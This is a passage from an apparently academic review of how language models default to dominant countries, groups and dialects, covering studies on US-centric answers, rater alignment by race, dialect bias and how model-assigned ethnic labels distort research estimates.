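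A second experiment suggests that the default country depends heavily on the language of the question. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) gave seven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek, 60 prompts on topics such as taxes and unemployment insurance, in English and Chinese. A bilingual annotator recorded which country's rules each response mainly assumed. With no other instructions, the American models assumed US rules in 29% of their English responses. In their Chinese responses, they assumed US rules less than 1% of the time and China's rules 43% of the time. The Chinese models showed the same pattern. A US example added to an answer about China would raise the bias score in LocQA but would not count as a US default in this experiment, which may explain much of the apparent disagreement between the two.

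Wang and Suresh also told the models to give a single answer. US rules then appeared in 74.5% of English-language responses across all seven models, and Chinese rules in 53.3% of Chinese-language responses. The instruction contained no information about the user's location, so a good part of the default came from the demand for one answer. The study can't separate the effects of training text, tuning, translation and any hidden instructions that companies add.

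Both LocQA and the prompts from Wang and Suresh concern facts about countries. Neither required a model to label a person, so applying their results to ethnic labels is an inference. The single-answer condition is probably the closer parallel to labelling, because a spreadsheet usually has room for one label per person, whereas a user who asks for an emergency number may benefit from a list covering several countries.

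### What instruction tuning changes

Mor-Lan and colleagues compared about a dozen open-weight base models with their instruction-tuned versions to isolate the effect of tuning. Base models tend to continue a question instead of answering it, so the prompts for both versions began with three solved questions whose answers are the same in every country, such as 2 + 2. The tuned models had a higher US bias in every model family, and larger models had more of it than smaller ones. Bias among countries that share a language tended to fall.

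The researchers attribute both the rise in US bias and the fall in bias among countries sharing a language to tuned models listing more answers per question. The longer lists included more countries, but the United States kept appearing on them. The increase in the number of answers correlated strongly with the rise in US bias ($r = 0.95$). Its correlation with the fall in bias among countries sharing a language was much weaker ($r = 0.47$) and not statistically significant ($p = 0.146$).

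The stronger correlation is partly a result of the scoring method. The model that judged the responses checked only for the US answer and for answers from countries on LocQA's list for the response's language. The lists for Japanese, Italian, Hebrew and Hindi each have one country. If a response in Japanese gave the figures for Japan, Britain, Germany and the United States, the judge would have recorded only the Japanese and American ones. The comparison is good evidence that tuned models add US answers, but it can't establish that they add them more often than British or German ones.

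Tuning seems to have much less effect on the underlying associations. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people", than to the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy". In the smallest OLMo 2 model, this preference rose most sharply in the first 7% of pre-training, the initial stage of training, and then stayed roughly level through all the later stages. In the three model families whose base and tuned versions they compared in detail, the preference for racial stereotypes was slightly weaker after tuning.

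The preference was also stronger for sentences whose words appeared together more often in the training text, as the frequency explanation predicts. But among models that differed only in their training data, removing Reddit raised the racial bias score on one benchmark and lowered it on another.

Yahia and colleagues measured probabilities for fixed sentences in models with at most 13 billion parameters, while LocQA measured freely written answers. The results could both be right if tuning leaves associations largely intact but changes which ones appear in a model's answers. Tuning doesn't always shift models towards the dominant group. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, the gap between White and Black annotators was smaller for tuned models than for base models.

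### Knowledge that a model has but doesn't use

Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, found that models gave far fewer American answers when the question named the country. This suggests that the models had the local knowledge but did not use it by default. For example, GPT-4o answered orange when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but correctly answered green when asked about pumpkins in Japan.

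The researchers tested seven models in English, Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali, using questions with a local and an American option, such as two first names or two cities. They compared accuracy on English questions that began with a line like "I live in Turkey" and on translated questions that gave no location. The difference usually exceeded 10 percentage points and reached 68 for one model in Bengali. It was smaller in larger models, falling from 37 points in Llama 3.1 8B to 20 in the 70B version.

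The two conditions also differed in language, so better performance in English could explain some of the gap. But adding one local word to the translated question, such as the name of a dish or a currency, removed most of it. The models already contained the knowledge, and a small cue was enough to bring it out. When the prompt gave no location, GPT-4o declined to choose in 64% of the questions about cities and 32% of those about names.

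Veselovsky and colleagues then changed Gemma 2 9B's internal state directly. They averaged its activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) over prompts that named a location, and subtracted the average over prompts that did not. The result is a vector $v$, which they added to the model's activations $h$ while it answered:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Without any mention of a location in the prompt, the share of city questions with a local answer rose from 43% to 80%. A vector computed only from questions about first names raised it to 67%. The model therefore seems to have a fairly general internal signal for answering from a local point of view, which the language of the question activates only weakly.

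*The Culture Within* (2026) found a similar pattern when it compared how well models matched documented behaviour in five English-speaking countries and 70 others. Llama, Gemma and Qwen models did better on the English-speaking countries by 22 to 26 points when they wrote freely, but by at most 11 when they chose from a list of options. They could often pick the right answer for a country from a list without producing it in free writing. Sun and colleagues also found this gap for cross-border communities.

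Mor-Lan and colleagues also repeated their questions with the country named. Among models that got more than 70% right, US answers made up a larger share of the remaining errors in the more accurate ones ($r = 0.64$). The share can rise even as the number of US errors falls. For example, if a weak model makes 40 errors, of which 4 are US answers, and a strong one makes 10, of which 2 are, the share doubles while the number halves. Still, the correlation suggests that general improvement removes other mistakes faster than it removes the US default.

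Missing knowledge therefore can't be the general explanation for these defaults, though it is still plausible for groups that rarely appear in text. It also can't explain why GPT-5.4 mini labelled many more voters White when only its reasoning setting changed.

### An experiment on ethnic labels

The best-supported explanation for the defaults is frequency in text of a particular language, rather than in the population. Tuning and the form of the question then affect how often a default appears in an answer. Models may leave the default category unstated because writers do, an explanation that is convincing but has not been tested directly on ethnicity. None of the experiments can separate the effect of power from that of frequency, and the same problem arose with the stories about South African names.

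Researchers could separate these causes by inventing a country. They would write thousands of news stories about two fictional peoples, the Tavari and the Osmeri, and add them to the training text of a small open model. They would change one feature of the stories at a time and train a new copy of the model on each version. They would then give each copy a story about a baker, with no clue to the baker's group, and ask it to label the baker.

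| Possible cause | What the researchers would change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | The share of people in the stories who are Tavari | "Tavari" labels rise and fall with that share |
| Omission | How often writers name each group | The model leaves out whichever group writers leave out |
| Instruction tuning | Whether tuning rewards one label, a list or "not stated" | Copies with the same base model give different labels |
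| Missing knowledge | The amount of text that describes the Osmeri | "Osmeri" labels become more common as descriptions increase |
| Power | Which group supplies the judges, employers and ministers | Labels favour the powerful group even when both are equally common |

Experiments of this size are feasible, since Yahia and colleagues were able to use 25 existing models of about a billion parameters that differed only in their training data. But models this small might not behave like the ones researchers use for labelling, particularly if inferring what writers leave unsaid depends on size, so the experiment would also need at least one larger model.

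The last row matters most to the dispute between critics and defenders of majority defaults. The researchers would have to give one group the powerful jobs while keeping the number of mentions equal, which is difficult because ministers appear in the news more than bakers do. If the model still assigned bakers whose group was unspecified to the powerful group, neither frequency nor omission could explain it, and the critics would have evidence that a model can learn the social ranking of groups as well as how often they are mentioned.

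## Whose judgement a model's labels reflect

When a labelling question has no correct answer, such as whether an article describes a baker offensively, a model's label may reflect a default viewpoint. The dominant group's standards can affect the label in two ways, which need separate tests. First, a model with no instructions about point of view might rate texts as White readers would. Researchers can test this by comparing its ratings with those of people from different groups. Second, a model might rate the same content differently when the writer's name or dialect changes. Researchers can test this without human raters by comparing the model's ratings of each version. A model can show either tendency without the other. For example, it could rate a joke's offensiveness as White readers would but give the joke the same rating whoever tells it.

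### One dataset, conflicting conclusions

Much of the evidence about readers comes from POPQUORN, a dataset of 45,000 judgements by 1,484 people in the United States who also stated their race, age and education. In the two parts relevant here, they rated how offensive Reddit comments were and how polite emails were, on a scale from 1 to 5.

Sun, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments*, gave these texts to nine models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 8B. For each text and group they calculated

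$$E = |m - \bar{h}_g|,$$

where $m$ is the model's rating and $\bar{h}_g$ is the average rating from group $g$. On politeness, all nine models had larger errors for Black and Asian raters than for White ones. On offensiveness, GPT-4's error was 0.22 points larger for each of the two groups. Sun, Choi and colleagues conclude that all nine models were closer to White raters on both tasks, but their detailed results include exceptions. On offensiveness, one small model was slightly closer to Black raters than to White ones, and two others showed no significant difference between them.

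In *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024) used the same dataset to test GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They compared each model's ratings with those of three individual raters per text, and adjusted for age, gender, education and occupation. The models' ratings were further from those of Black raters than from those of White raters, by about 0.2 points on offensiveness and 0.15 on politeness. There was no significant gap for Asian raters. The models' offensiveness ratings were also further from those of older raters, by about 0.01 points per year of age. Together, these traits explained little of the variation in how far the models' ratings were from those of individual raters.

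Schäfer and colleagues also looked for a default by changing the prompt. Some prompts gave the model a demographic identity, others gave it irrelevant details such as a zodiac sign and a house number, and neutral ones gave it neither. If the model's default were a White rater, a White identity should change its ratings least. GPT-4o's offensiveness ratings fit this prediction only weakly, moving by 0.18 points on average with a White identity and 0.22 with a Black one. Claude's moved by 0.16 and 0.15 points respectively. The irrelevant details sometimes moved ratings more than the demographic ones did, but not consistently. Schäfer and colleagues therefore decline to name a default persona, even though their first analysis found the models closer to White raters than to Black ones.

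The two results are compatible. If a model has not accurately learned how Black readers judge politeness, its ratings may barely change when it is told to answer as a Black person, and they may still be far from those readers' ratings.

*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) reaches the most reassuring conclusion, that under-representing any group's views "is not a substantial concern". Brown and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash on the two POPQUORN tasks and two datasets of toxic comments, with three prompts for each. The models agreed more often with White raters on both POPQUORN tasks, but more often with non-White raters on the only toxicity dataset with information about race. The reported probabilities of agreement with particular groups all fell between 0.46 and 0.55.

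Disagreement among the human raters predicted the models' agreement with them far better than demographics did. This is partly because any single answer matches only half the raters when half call a comment toxic and half do not. There could still be a racial gap, because raters may disagree by race. If six White raters give a comment a 1 and two Black raters give it a 4, a model that answers 1 matches only the White raters. To check whether controlling for disagreement had hidden such gaps, Brown and colleagues removed the control, and their results hardly changed.

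### How the method changes the answer

Averaging probably explains part of the gap that Sun, Choi and colleagues found. Each Reddit comment has eight or nine ratings, most of them from White people, and a third of the comments have no rating from a Black person. The White average therefore evens out individual quirks better than the Black average, which is often based on a single person's rating.

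Suppose that Black and White readers have identical views, that their ratings of a comment follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that the model predicts the mean perfectly. The expected distance between the model and the average of $n$ raters is then

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}}.$$

With $\sigma = 1$, this is 0.33 for six White raters and 0.80 for one Black rater. The model looks much closer to White raters even though the groups do not differ. Real models do not predict the mean exactly, which makes the distortion smaller but does not change its direction.

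Schäfer and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the models with one person at a time. The gap for Asian raters disappeared, as one would expect if averaging had caused it, but the gap for Black raters remained. However, they also used different models and fewer ratings, which could have affected the results. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, the racial gaps also shrank after a correction for the number of raters, but mostly kept their order.

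Brown and colleagues made two choices that could hide a gap. They counted only exact matches, so a model that answered 2 when the rater chose 3 scored no better than one that answered 5. They also combined everyone who was not White into one group. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (Alipour, Sen and colleagues, 2024) shows the effect of combining them, because it kept the groups separate across five datasets with 219,359 annotations. The table gives the correlation between GPT-4o mini's ratings and each group's average, where 1 would be a perfect linear match.

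| Dataset | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators with Attitudes | – | 0.72 | – | 0.80 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| NLPositionality | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| POPQUORN (offensiveness) | 0.48 | 0.42 | – | 0.67 |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

NLPositionality is the dataset on which Brown and colleagues found more agreement with non-White raters. In the table, GPT-4o mini agrees with Asian raters on this dataset almost as closely as with White raters, but much less closely with Black raters. Asian raters supplied nearly three times as many annotations as Black raters, so the result for a combined "non-White" group is weak evidence about agreement with Black raters.

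The studies also counted the dataset's raters differently. Brown and colleagues coded the race of some raters and classed 28% of them as White, whereas White raters supplied 62% of the annotations that Alipour and colleagues used. The first figure is a share of people and the second a share of annotations, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the studies sorted or excluded raters by different rules.

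Only the gap between Black and White raters was consistent across all five datasets. Averaging could have inflated this gap too, because White raters were the largest group in every dataset. Alipour and colleagues avoided this problem by running a regression on individual annotations, and still found that the models matched Black raters less often than White raters. The models matched about 60% of annotations overall, and relative to that rate, the regression coefficient implies a match rate of about 57% for a Black rater. The estimate for Asian raters was about the same, although their gap was not consistent across datasets.

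That regression controlled for three confounders that could produce an apparent racial gap: how hard a text is to rate, how easily a rater takes offence compared with others who saw the text, and how much the rater agrees with members of the same group. Adding these and the rating itself raised the pseudo-$R^2$, a measure of how well a regression fits, from 0.015 to 0.213. Alipour and colleagues take this as evidence that demographics matter much less than other factors.

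The comparison is uneven because two of the three confounders use the same rating that the model is supposed to match, and a rating far from everyone else's is bound to be harder to match. Controlling for readiness to take offence could also remove part of the effect being studied, if Black readers object to some comments because of experiences that White readers have not had. However, the coefficient for Black raters grew in magnitude with the controls, from −0.07 to −0.12, so the controls do not explain the gap.

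The findings of Brown and colleagues and Alipour and colleagues differ less than their conclusions suggest. Brown and colleagues' discussion implies that 0.5 on their scale means equal agreement. If so, a coefficient of 0.12 corresponds to 0.53, well within their range of 0.46 to 0.55. One team calls an effect of this size unsubstantial, and the other calls it a consistent bias.

These studies suggest that models match Black raters slightly less often than White raters, while the evidence for other groups is mixed. But the studies are not independent, since all four use POPQUORN. Only 65 of the 262 people who rated offensiveness in POPQUORN were not White, so the offensiveness findings for Black raters come from a few dozen people at most.

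Newer models have had less testing on race. Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on POPQUORN, but grouped raters by age, gender and education, not race. GPT-5.2 was least accurate for people aged 50 and over. In one example, raters aged 18 to 29 gave "Women's studies is dumb though, stop defending your degree?" the highest score for offensiveness, while most of those over 50 gave it the lowest. When Mehrotra and colleagues used GPT-5.2's offensiveness ratings alone to estimate each age group's average, with no examples in the prompt, the confidence intervals contained the true average in only 12% of trials.

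*The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compared models' judgements with those of raters from different world regions. When it built profiles of the models' judgements from three datasets other than the raters' own, the models matched women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania most closely and men aged 18 to 30 from Sub-Saharan Africa least. When it built the profiles from the raters' dataset, the best-matching group varied from model to model. A clear result from testing one model on one dataset may therefore not hold for another model.

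### A White observer and no observer

In *Multimodal Large Language Models Predict Urban Safety Perception*, Beneduce, Lepri and Luca (2025) applied the persona test to pictures. They showed four models 1,530 street photographs from 56 cities and asked whether each place was safe or unsafe. They then repeated the question with an opening sentence that gave the observer a race or ethnicity. The table shows the percentage of photographs that each model called unsafe, averaged across the cities and rounded to whole numbers.

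| Observer | LLaVA 1.6 7B | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not specified | 6 | 26 | 22 | 19 |
| White | 7 | 23 | 22 | 21 |
| Middle Eastern or North African | 16 | 24 | 25 | 20 |
| Hispanic | 14 | 25 | 29 | 24 |
| Black | 28 | 23 | 44 | 29 |
| Native American | 44 | 43 | 40 | 25 |

Making the observer White never changed the result by more than 3 percentage points. Making the observer Black doubled the figure for Qwen and raised GPT-5.1's by 10 points, but slightly lowered Gemini's. GPT-5.1's answers without a persona were closer to those for a Middle Eastern observer than to those for a White one, and Gemini's were closer to those for a Hispanic observer.

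Beneduce and colleagues also measured how often each persona gave the same answer as the unspecified observer for the same photograph. The White persona had the highest average agreement, about 94%, but agreement will be high whenever few answers are "unsafe". For example, LLaVA labelled 6% of photographs unsafe without a persona and 7% with a White one, so the two sets of answers would agree on about 87% of photographs even if no photograph was labelled unsafe in both.

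These results don't show that the models judge streets as White people do, because the study had no ratings from White, Black or Native American viewers for comparison. The models also rated far fewer places unsafe than the volunteers whose votes the study used as the correct answers: the volunteers' votes classed about half of the photographs as unsafe, while no model classed more than about a quarter that way.

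The results are better evidence that "White" is unmarked. Adding the word changes little, as it did in the comments on school essays and in the urn experiment, while adding "Native American" leads the model to portray somebody more exposed to danger. Human ratings would be needed to tell whether this reflects real differences in how people see streets or a stereotype about who feels threatened.

### The same text with a different name or dialect

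In real annotation work, nobody tells the model who wrote a text, but it can still pick up identity cues from the text itself. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested how such cues affect labels in 19 models from nine organisations, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. The tests ran from January to March 2026 and produced more than 4 million judgements.

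The first experiment varied only the speaker's name. Each text was a bland introduction such as "I enjoy quiet moments at home. Routine suits me fine." The speaker had one of 200 first names that Törnberg selected as typically White (such as Karen), Black, Hispanic, Asian or Arab. The models answered 39 yes-or-no questions about the speaker, such as whether they were intelligent or lazy. For each question, the gap is the share of "yes" answers for a minority name minus the share for a White name.

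Most gaps were small. Models called people with Black names self-disciplined 6 percentage points less often than people with White names. They called people with Asian names intelligent 4 points more often but confident 4 points less often, and people with Hispanic names "poor" 2 points more often. Of the 2,964 combinations of model, question and group, 116 showed a statistically significant gap after correction for the number of tests.

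Törnberg places more weight on how often the models agreed. Of the 19 models, 18 rated people with Black names as more aggressive, although the average gap was about 1 point and significant in only one model. Such agreement would be very unlikely if each model's result were an independent coin toss. But the models were trained on overlapping text and given the same names, so an oddity in the list could shift all their ratings in the same direction. The Arab names, for example, include Rajesh, which is Indian, and Arlene. The agreement is good evidence that something in the materials affects the models similarly, but weaker evidence that the cause is the ethnicity the names were meant to signal.

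In the second experiment, Törnberg wrote 15 introductions and 20 angry or frustrated messages in Standard American English, then rewrote them with the same content in African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. The changes included double negatives, "ain't", and "be" for habitual actions, as in "she be working late". The table compares the average gaps across the 19 models on questions that appeared in both experiments. A value of −0.774 means the share of "yes" answers fell by 77.4 percentage points.

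| Question about the text or speaker | Black name instead of White name | African American English instead of Standard American English |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −0.009 | −0.774 |
| Educated speaker | −0.020 | −0.688 |
| Self-disciplined | −0.060 | −0.148 |
| Hireable | +0.031 | −0.305 |

All 19 models rated the tone of the African American English texts as less professional, with gaps from 0.145 to 0.988. All 19 also rated the messages as angrier, and 18 rated them as more toxic. Llama 4 Maverick, which had some of the most extreme results, labelled 0.4% of speakers as drug users when their introductions were in Standard American English and 27% when the same introductions were in African American English.

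The largest gap, on professional tone, is not the clearest evidence of racial bias, because judgements of tone depend partly on dialect. Many employers expect the standard dialect, so a model's "no" may accurately reflect that expectation. Törnberg correctly replies that nothing in the grammar of African American English justifies the penalty, but "professional" is a social judgement. Researchers who use this label need to know that it largely records whether the writer uses the dialect that employers prefer. The drug-use labels are harder to defend, since using "ain't" has no bearing on whether somebody takes drugs.

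Two features of the design may have enlarged the gaps. Each batch of ten texts usually mixed the dialects, which may have prompted the model to contrast them, whereas a real dataset might contain few texts in African American English. Törnberg also added dialect features systematically from a list, so some texts may sound more strongly dialectal than ordinary writing. The table does not show that dialect bias is dozens of times larger than name bias, because a first name and a whole dialect do not convey race equally strongly.

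### Why hireability changes direction

Names and dialect had opposite effects on hireability ratings. All 19 models rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable than people with White names, although the gap was not significant in any single model. For Arab names the advantage was 7.6 points, significant in 12 models. By contrast, when researchers send employers matched applications, those with minority names get fewer callbacks. Yet all 19 models rated speakers of African American English as less hireable, by 30 points on average.

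Törnberg suggests that instruction tuning overcorrected for the best-known kind of discrimination. Anyone can change "Emily" to "Lakisha" on a job application and see whether a model's answer changes, so developers have a strong reason to fix it. Dialect bias is harder to check and may have received less attention. This explanation fits earlier work by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues, which *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) summarises. The models they tested expressed fairly positive views of African Americans when a prompt mentioned race but negative ones when only the dialect implied it.

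The explanation is plausible but untested, because Törnberg did not compare base models with their tuned versions. If it is right, base models should show no advantage for minority names, or even a penalty, and tuning should leave the dialect gap mostly unchanged. Either way, a researcher who tested only how a model treats names in hiring would find a small bias in favour of Black applicants and could miss a large one against people who write in African American English.

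### Standard English as the unmarked form

Standard American English is the unmarked form in these tests, meaning that models draw few conclusions about a writer who uses it. Black and White Americans both write it, and readers seldom notice that it is a dialect. African American English is marked, so models treat its use as information about the writer.

A model can also attach a default label to an unmarked form, such as a standard dialect. Törnberg removed anything about schooling from the introductions, yet Llama 4 Maverick labelled 96% of the speakers of Standard American English "educated", compared with 0.4% of the speakers of African American English. The model inferred education from the standard dialect, much as a model might write "White" beside Karen Miller's name when her article doesn't mention race.

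Models also treat standard English as the default, even partway through a passage in another dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) gave six open-weight models passages in African American English and compared the probabilities they assigned to different continuations. All six systematically favoured continuations in Standard American English. Double negatives such as "ain't nobody" triggered this preference most strongly. The study measured only examples that human annotators judged natural, which makes it less likely that the bias comes only from clumsy imitation of the dialect.

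One explanation is the training process. *Dialect vs Demographics* cites research finding that African American English makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets, although more than 30 million people speak it. Automatic quality and toxicity filters remove a disproportionate share of text in the dialect. Reward models, which score a model's answers during tuning, are also about 4 percentage points less accurate on such text and often score it lower. Tuning therefore steers models further towards the standard dialect.

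Choosing a model from another country doesn't avoid the problem. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) tested ten models from Western, East Asian, Middle Eastern and European developers. All ten made more negative associations with speakers of African American English as roommates, and nine did so with them as neighbours.

### A Dutch test

These names and dialects are all American, so they can't show whether models treat other countries' standard languages the same way. In *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026) studied Straattaal ("street language"), which developed among young people in multicultural Dutch cities. It mixes Dutch with words from Sranan (a language of Suriname), Moroccan languages, Papiamento and English. A speaker might say *doekoe* for money instead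 of the Standard Dutch *geld*.

The researchers gave seven models 75 Straattaal words and their Standard Dutch equivalents. For each word, the model had to choose between a name that suggested a migration background, such as Samira, and one that did not, such as Laura. A score of 1 means the model matched every Straattaal word with the first kind of name and every Standard Dutch word with the second. A score of 0 means there was no overall pattern.

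Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 0.87 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.80, meaning they matched about nine words in ten to the stereotypical name. Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.67, and Qwen3-30B was close to neutral at 0.05. Forty Dutch people did a shorter version of the task and scored 0.84, so the highest-scoring models reproduced an association that Dutch speakers share.

The models also rated, from 0 to 100, how strongly they associated each way of speaking with a migration background. GPT-5.1 rated Straattaal 50 points higher than Standard Dutch, and human participants rated it 45 points higher. Qwen3-30B rated it 18 points lower, mainly because of its answers when told to respond as a Straattaal speaker.

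These results extend the idea of an unmarked standard to another language, but they measure associations, not labels. Straattaal developed in communities with many migrants, so a model could score highly by drawing on that fact. It could even do so without identifying Straattaal, by matching words of foreign origin to foreign-sounding names. The task also required the model to choose one of the two names, whereas a researcher labelling Dutch texts might allow "not stated".

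A model can also associate Straattaal with migrants without having a low opinion of them. Human participants rated Straattaal 44 points more negatively than Standard Dutch, compared with 10 points for GPT-5.1 and 6 for Claude. The difference between people and the models is smaller than it looks, because the models' averages include answers given from the point of view of a Straattaal speaker, which favoured Straattaal.

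The closest equivalent to Törnberg's dialect experiment would involve giving a model the same self-introduction in Standard Dutch and in Straattaal, then asking it whether the speaker is hireable. For German, Oldenhof and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bui and colleagues that came nearer to this. The models in that study linked dialect speakers with traits such as carelessness and lack of education, and those associations affected the models' decisions in simulated hiring.

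## How default labels change research findings

Researchers usually want labels to compare groups, for example to find out whether banks reject Black business owners more often than White ones. A tool that labels many Black owners "White" adds them to the White group, which makes the two groups look more alike. Defaults that favour the largest group can therefore hide an inequality, although in some conditions the same errors exaggerate it.

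### How wrong labels shrink a gap

Suppose two surnames have 100 bearers each. The first surname has 60 White and 40 Black bearers, and the second has 20 White and 80 Black bearers. Suppose also that 20% of White people and 73% of Black people are registered Democrats, whichever surname they have, so the true gap between the two groups is 53 percentage points.

Suppose two surnames are equally common. People with the first are 60% White and 40% Black, and people with the second are 20% White and 80% Black. For both surnames, 20% of White people and 73% of Black people are Democrats. A tool that picks the most probable race for each surname labels everyone with the first White and everyone with the second Black. The share of Democrats is then $0.6 \times 20 + 0.4 \times 73 = 41.2\%$ among people labelled White and $0.2 \times 20 + 0.8 \times 73 = 62.4\%$ among people labelled Black. The measured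 gap is 21.2 points instead of the true 53, even though the tool had the exact racial mix of both surnames and labelled 70% of people correctly.

The general rule is

$$\text{observed gap} = (a - b) \times \text{true gap},$$

where $a$ is the share of people labelled White who are White, and $b$ is the share of people labelled Black who are White. Here $a - b$ is $0.6 - 0.2$, so 40% of the gap survives. Perfect labels would preserve all of it, and labels unrelated to race would remove it completely. The rule holds when there are only two groups and the mislabelled people are typical of their own race. Real data often break both conditions.

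Hard labels also change the apparent size of each group. Dong, Schein and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing discretization-induced bias in demographic prediction*, examined a commercial voter file that campaigns and academics use. Among 6.4 million North Carolina voters who had reported their race, the file labelled 28.2% fewer people as Black than had reported being Black, a shortfall of more than 400,000. Errors in the underlying probabilities accounted for 16.3 percentage points of this shortfall, and picking each voter's most probable category accounted for the other 11.9.

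In 48 states, the labels in the same file undercounted voters of colour relative to the file's own probabilities. In Hawaii and Washington, DC, where White voters are not the largest group, the labels overcounted Asian and Black voters respectively. The default in this file therefore mostly favoured the largest group, as defenders of majority guesses would expect, but it still made smaller groups look smaller than they were.

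### A test on North Carolina voters

Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, measured how much such errors distort published estimates. They sampled 19,998 people from North Carolina's voter file, which records self-reported race. The sample contained 5,000 White, 5,000 Black, 5,000 Hispanic and 2,998 Asian voters, plus 2,000 who reported another category, such as American Indian. The researchers labelled everyone with Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen 2.5 7B and several older name-based tools. They then added each voter's party registration and age so they could calculate every gap between groups twice, once from self-reports and once from labels.

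The language models received a full name and the country code "US", and could answer "Unknown". The instruction described the people as academic authors because the researchers used the same wording in a separate test on scholars. Black people are a smaller share of American academics than of this sample, so the wording may have pushed ambiguous names towards "White". The study did not compare this wording with an instruction about voters.

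The tool that used only surnames labelled 82.0% of Black voters White. Its confusion matrix implies that about 39% of the people it labelled White were White and about a third were Black. The table compares the self-reports with the hard labels from six tools. According to the self-reports, 73.3% of Black voters and 20.4% of White voters were registered Democrats, and White voters were 4.3 years older on average.

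| Source of labels | Black share of sample (%) | Black–White gap in Democratic registration (points) | White–Black gap in age (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reports | 25.0 | 52.9 | 4.3 |
| Surname only | 5.5 | 19.5 | 1.2 |
| BISG with neighbourhood data | 22.7 | 28.9 | 1.6 |
| pyethnicity | 22.2 | 27.2 | 3.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.7 | 33.8 | 10.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.1 | 25.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 20.4 | 18.5 | 4.8 |

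Hard labels from every tool understated the gap in Democratic registration, by 36% (Haiku) to 65% (Qwen). The sample's unusual mix could explain part of this, since only a quarter of its voters were White. When Pipal and colleagues reweighted the sample to match the state's voters, the labels still understated the gap by 25% to 63%.

Haiku's apparent lead over pyethnicity, an older neural network trained on voter files, came from the names Haiku skipped. Among voters from the four main groups, Haiku labelled only 50.5%, and 89.3% of those labels were right, which makes it look like the best tool on the usual measure. Pyethnicity was right on 90.0% of the same people. When the researchers let pyethnicity skip names too, keeping only its most confident half, its accuracy rose to 94.1%. Haiku also had trouble with the names that simpler methods get wrong. When the surname-only tool was wrong,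 Haiku gave a label 30.5% of the time, and 57.5% of those labels were right.

Haiku left 75% of Black voters and 68% of White voters without a label, but only 18% of Hispanic voters. As a result, its labels implied a Black share of 9.7% in a sample that was 25% Black, even though about 96% of the people it labelled Black were Black.

Because the tools used fixed lists, none could correctly label the 2,000 voters outside the four main categories. The surname-only tool labelled 67% of them White. A researcher without self-reports could not have removed these people from the White group beforehand.

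### When missing labels distort a gap

Haiku's labels made the age gap more than twice its true size, mainly because of which voters Haiku left out. The rule from the two-surname example can't explain this increase, because under that rule gaps can only shrink or reverse.

Pipal and colleagues separate the two sources of error. Let $\Delta$ be the true gap, $\hat{\Delta}$ the gap according to a tool's labels, and $\Delta_S$ the gap that self-reports give among only the voters whom the tool labelled. Then

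$$\hat{\Delta} - \Delta = \underbrace{(\hat{\Delta} - \Delta_S)}_{\text{misclassification}} + \underbrace{(\Delta_S - \Delta)}_{\text{selection}}.$$

For Haiku, the true gap was 4.3 years. Among the voters it labelled, the gap by self-reported race was about 8.7 years, so selection added 4.4 years and would have doubled the estimate even if every label had been correct. Haiku's wrong labels widened the gap further, to 10.3 years.

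Most of the selection came from "Unknown" answers. Black voters for whom Haiku answered "Unknown" were 55.0 years old on average, compared with 50.1 for all Black voters. Those it explicitly refused to classify were younger than average, at 47.5, which offset part of the effect. The voters it labelled Black were only 42 on average. Younger Black Americans may have more distinctive first names, which would make them easier to label, but the study couldn't confirm this.

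A researcher who noticed that Haiku had labelled too few Black voters might try to compensate by giving more weight to each one it did label. This would correct the Black share of the sample but not the age gap, because the labelled Black voters would still be unusually young.

Filling the blanks with pyethnicity's labels worked much better for age, bringing the estimate to within about 0.1 years of the truth. But it also reduced the estimated gap in Democratic registration from 33.8 points to 26.7, further from the true 52.9, because it added pyethnicity's errors.

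Abstention also depends on details of the prompt that a published study might not mention. In a trial with 200 voters, telling Haiku that the results were for aggregate research raised its coverage from 50% to 82% and cut its accuracy from 80% to 61%. In another test, adding the voter's county reduced coverage from 54% to 31%, although the county is useful evidence about race. Gemini and Qwen labelled more than 90% of voters from the four main groups, so selection contributed little to their errors.

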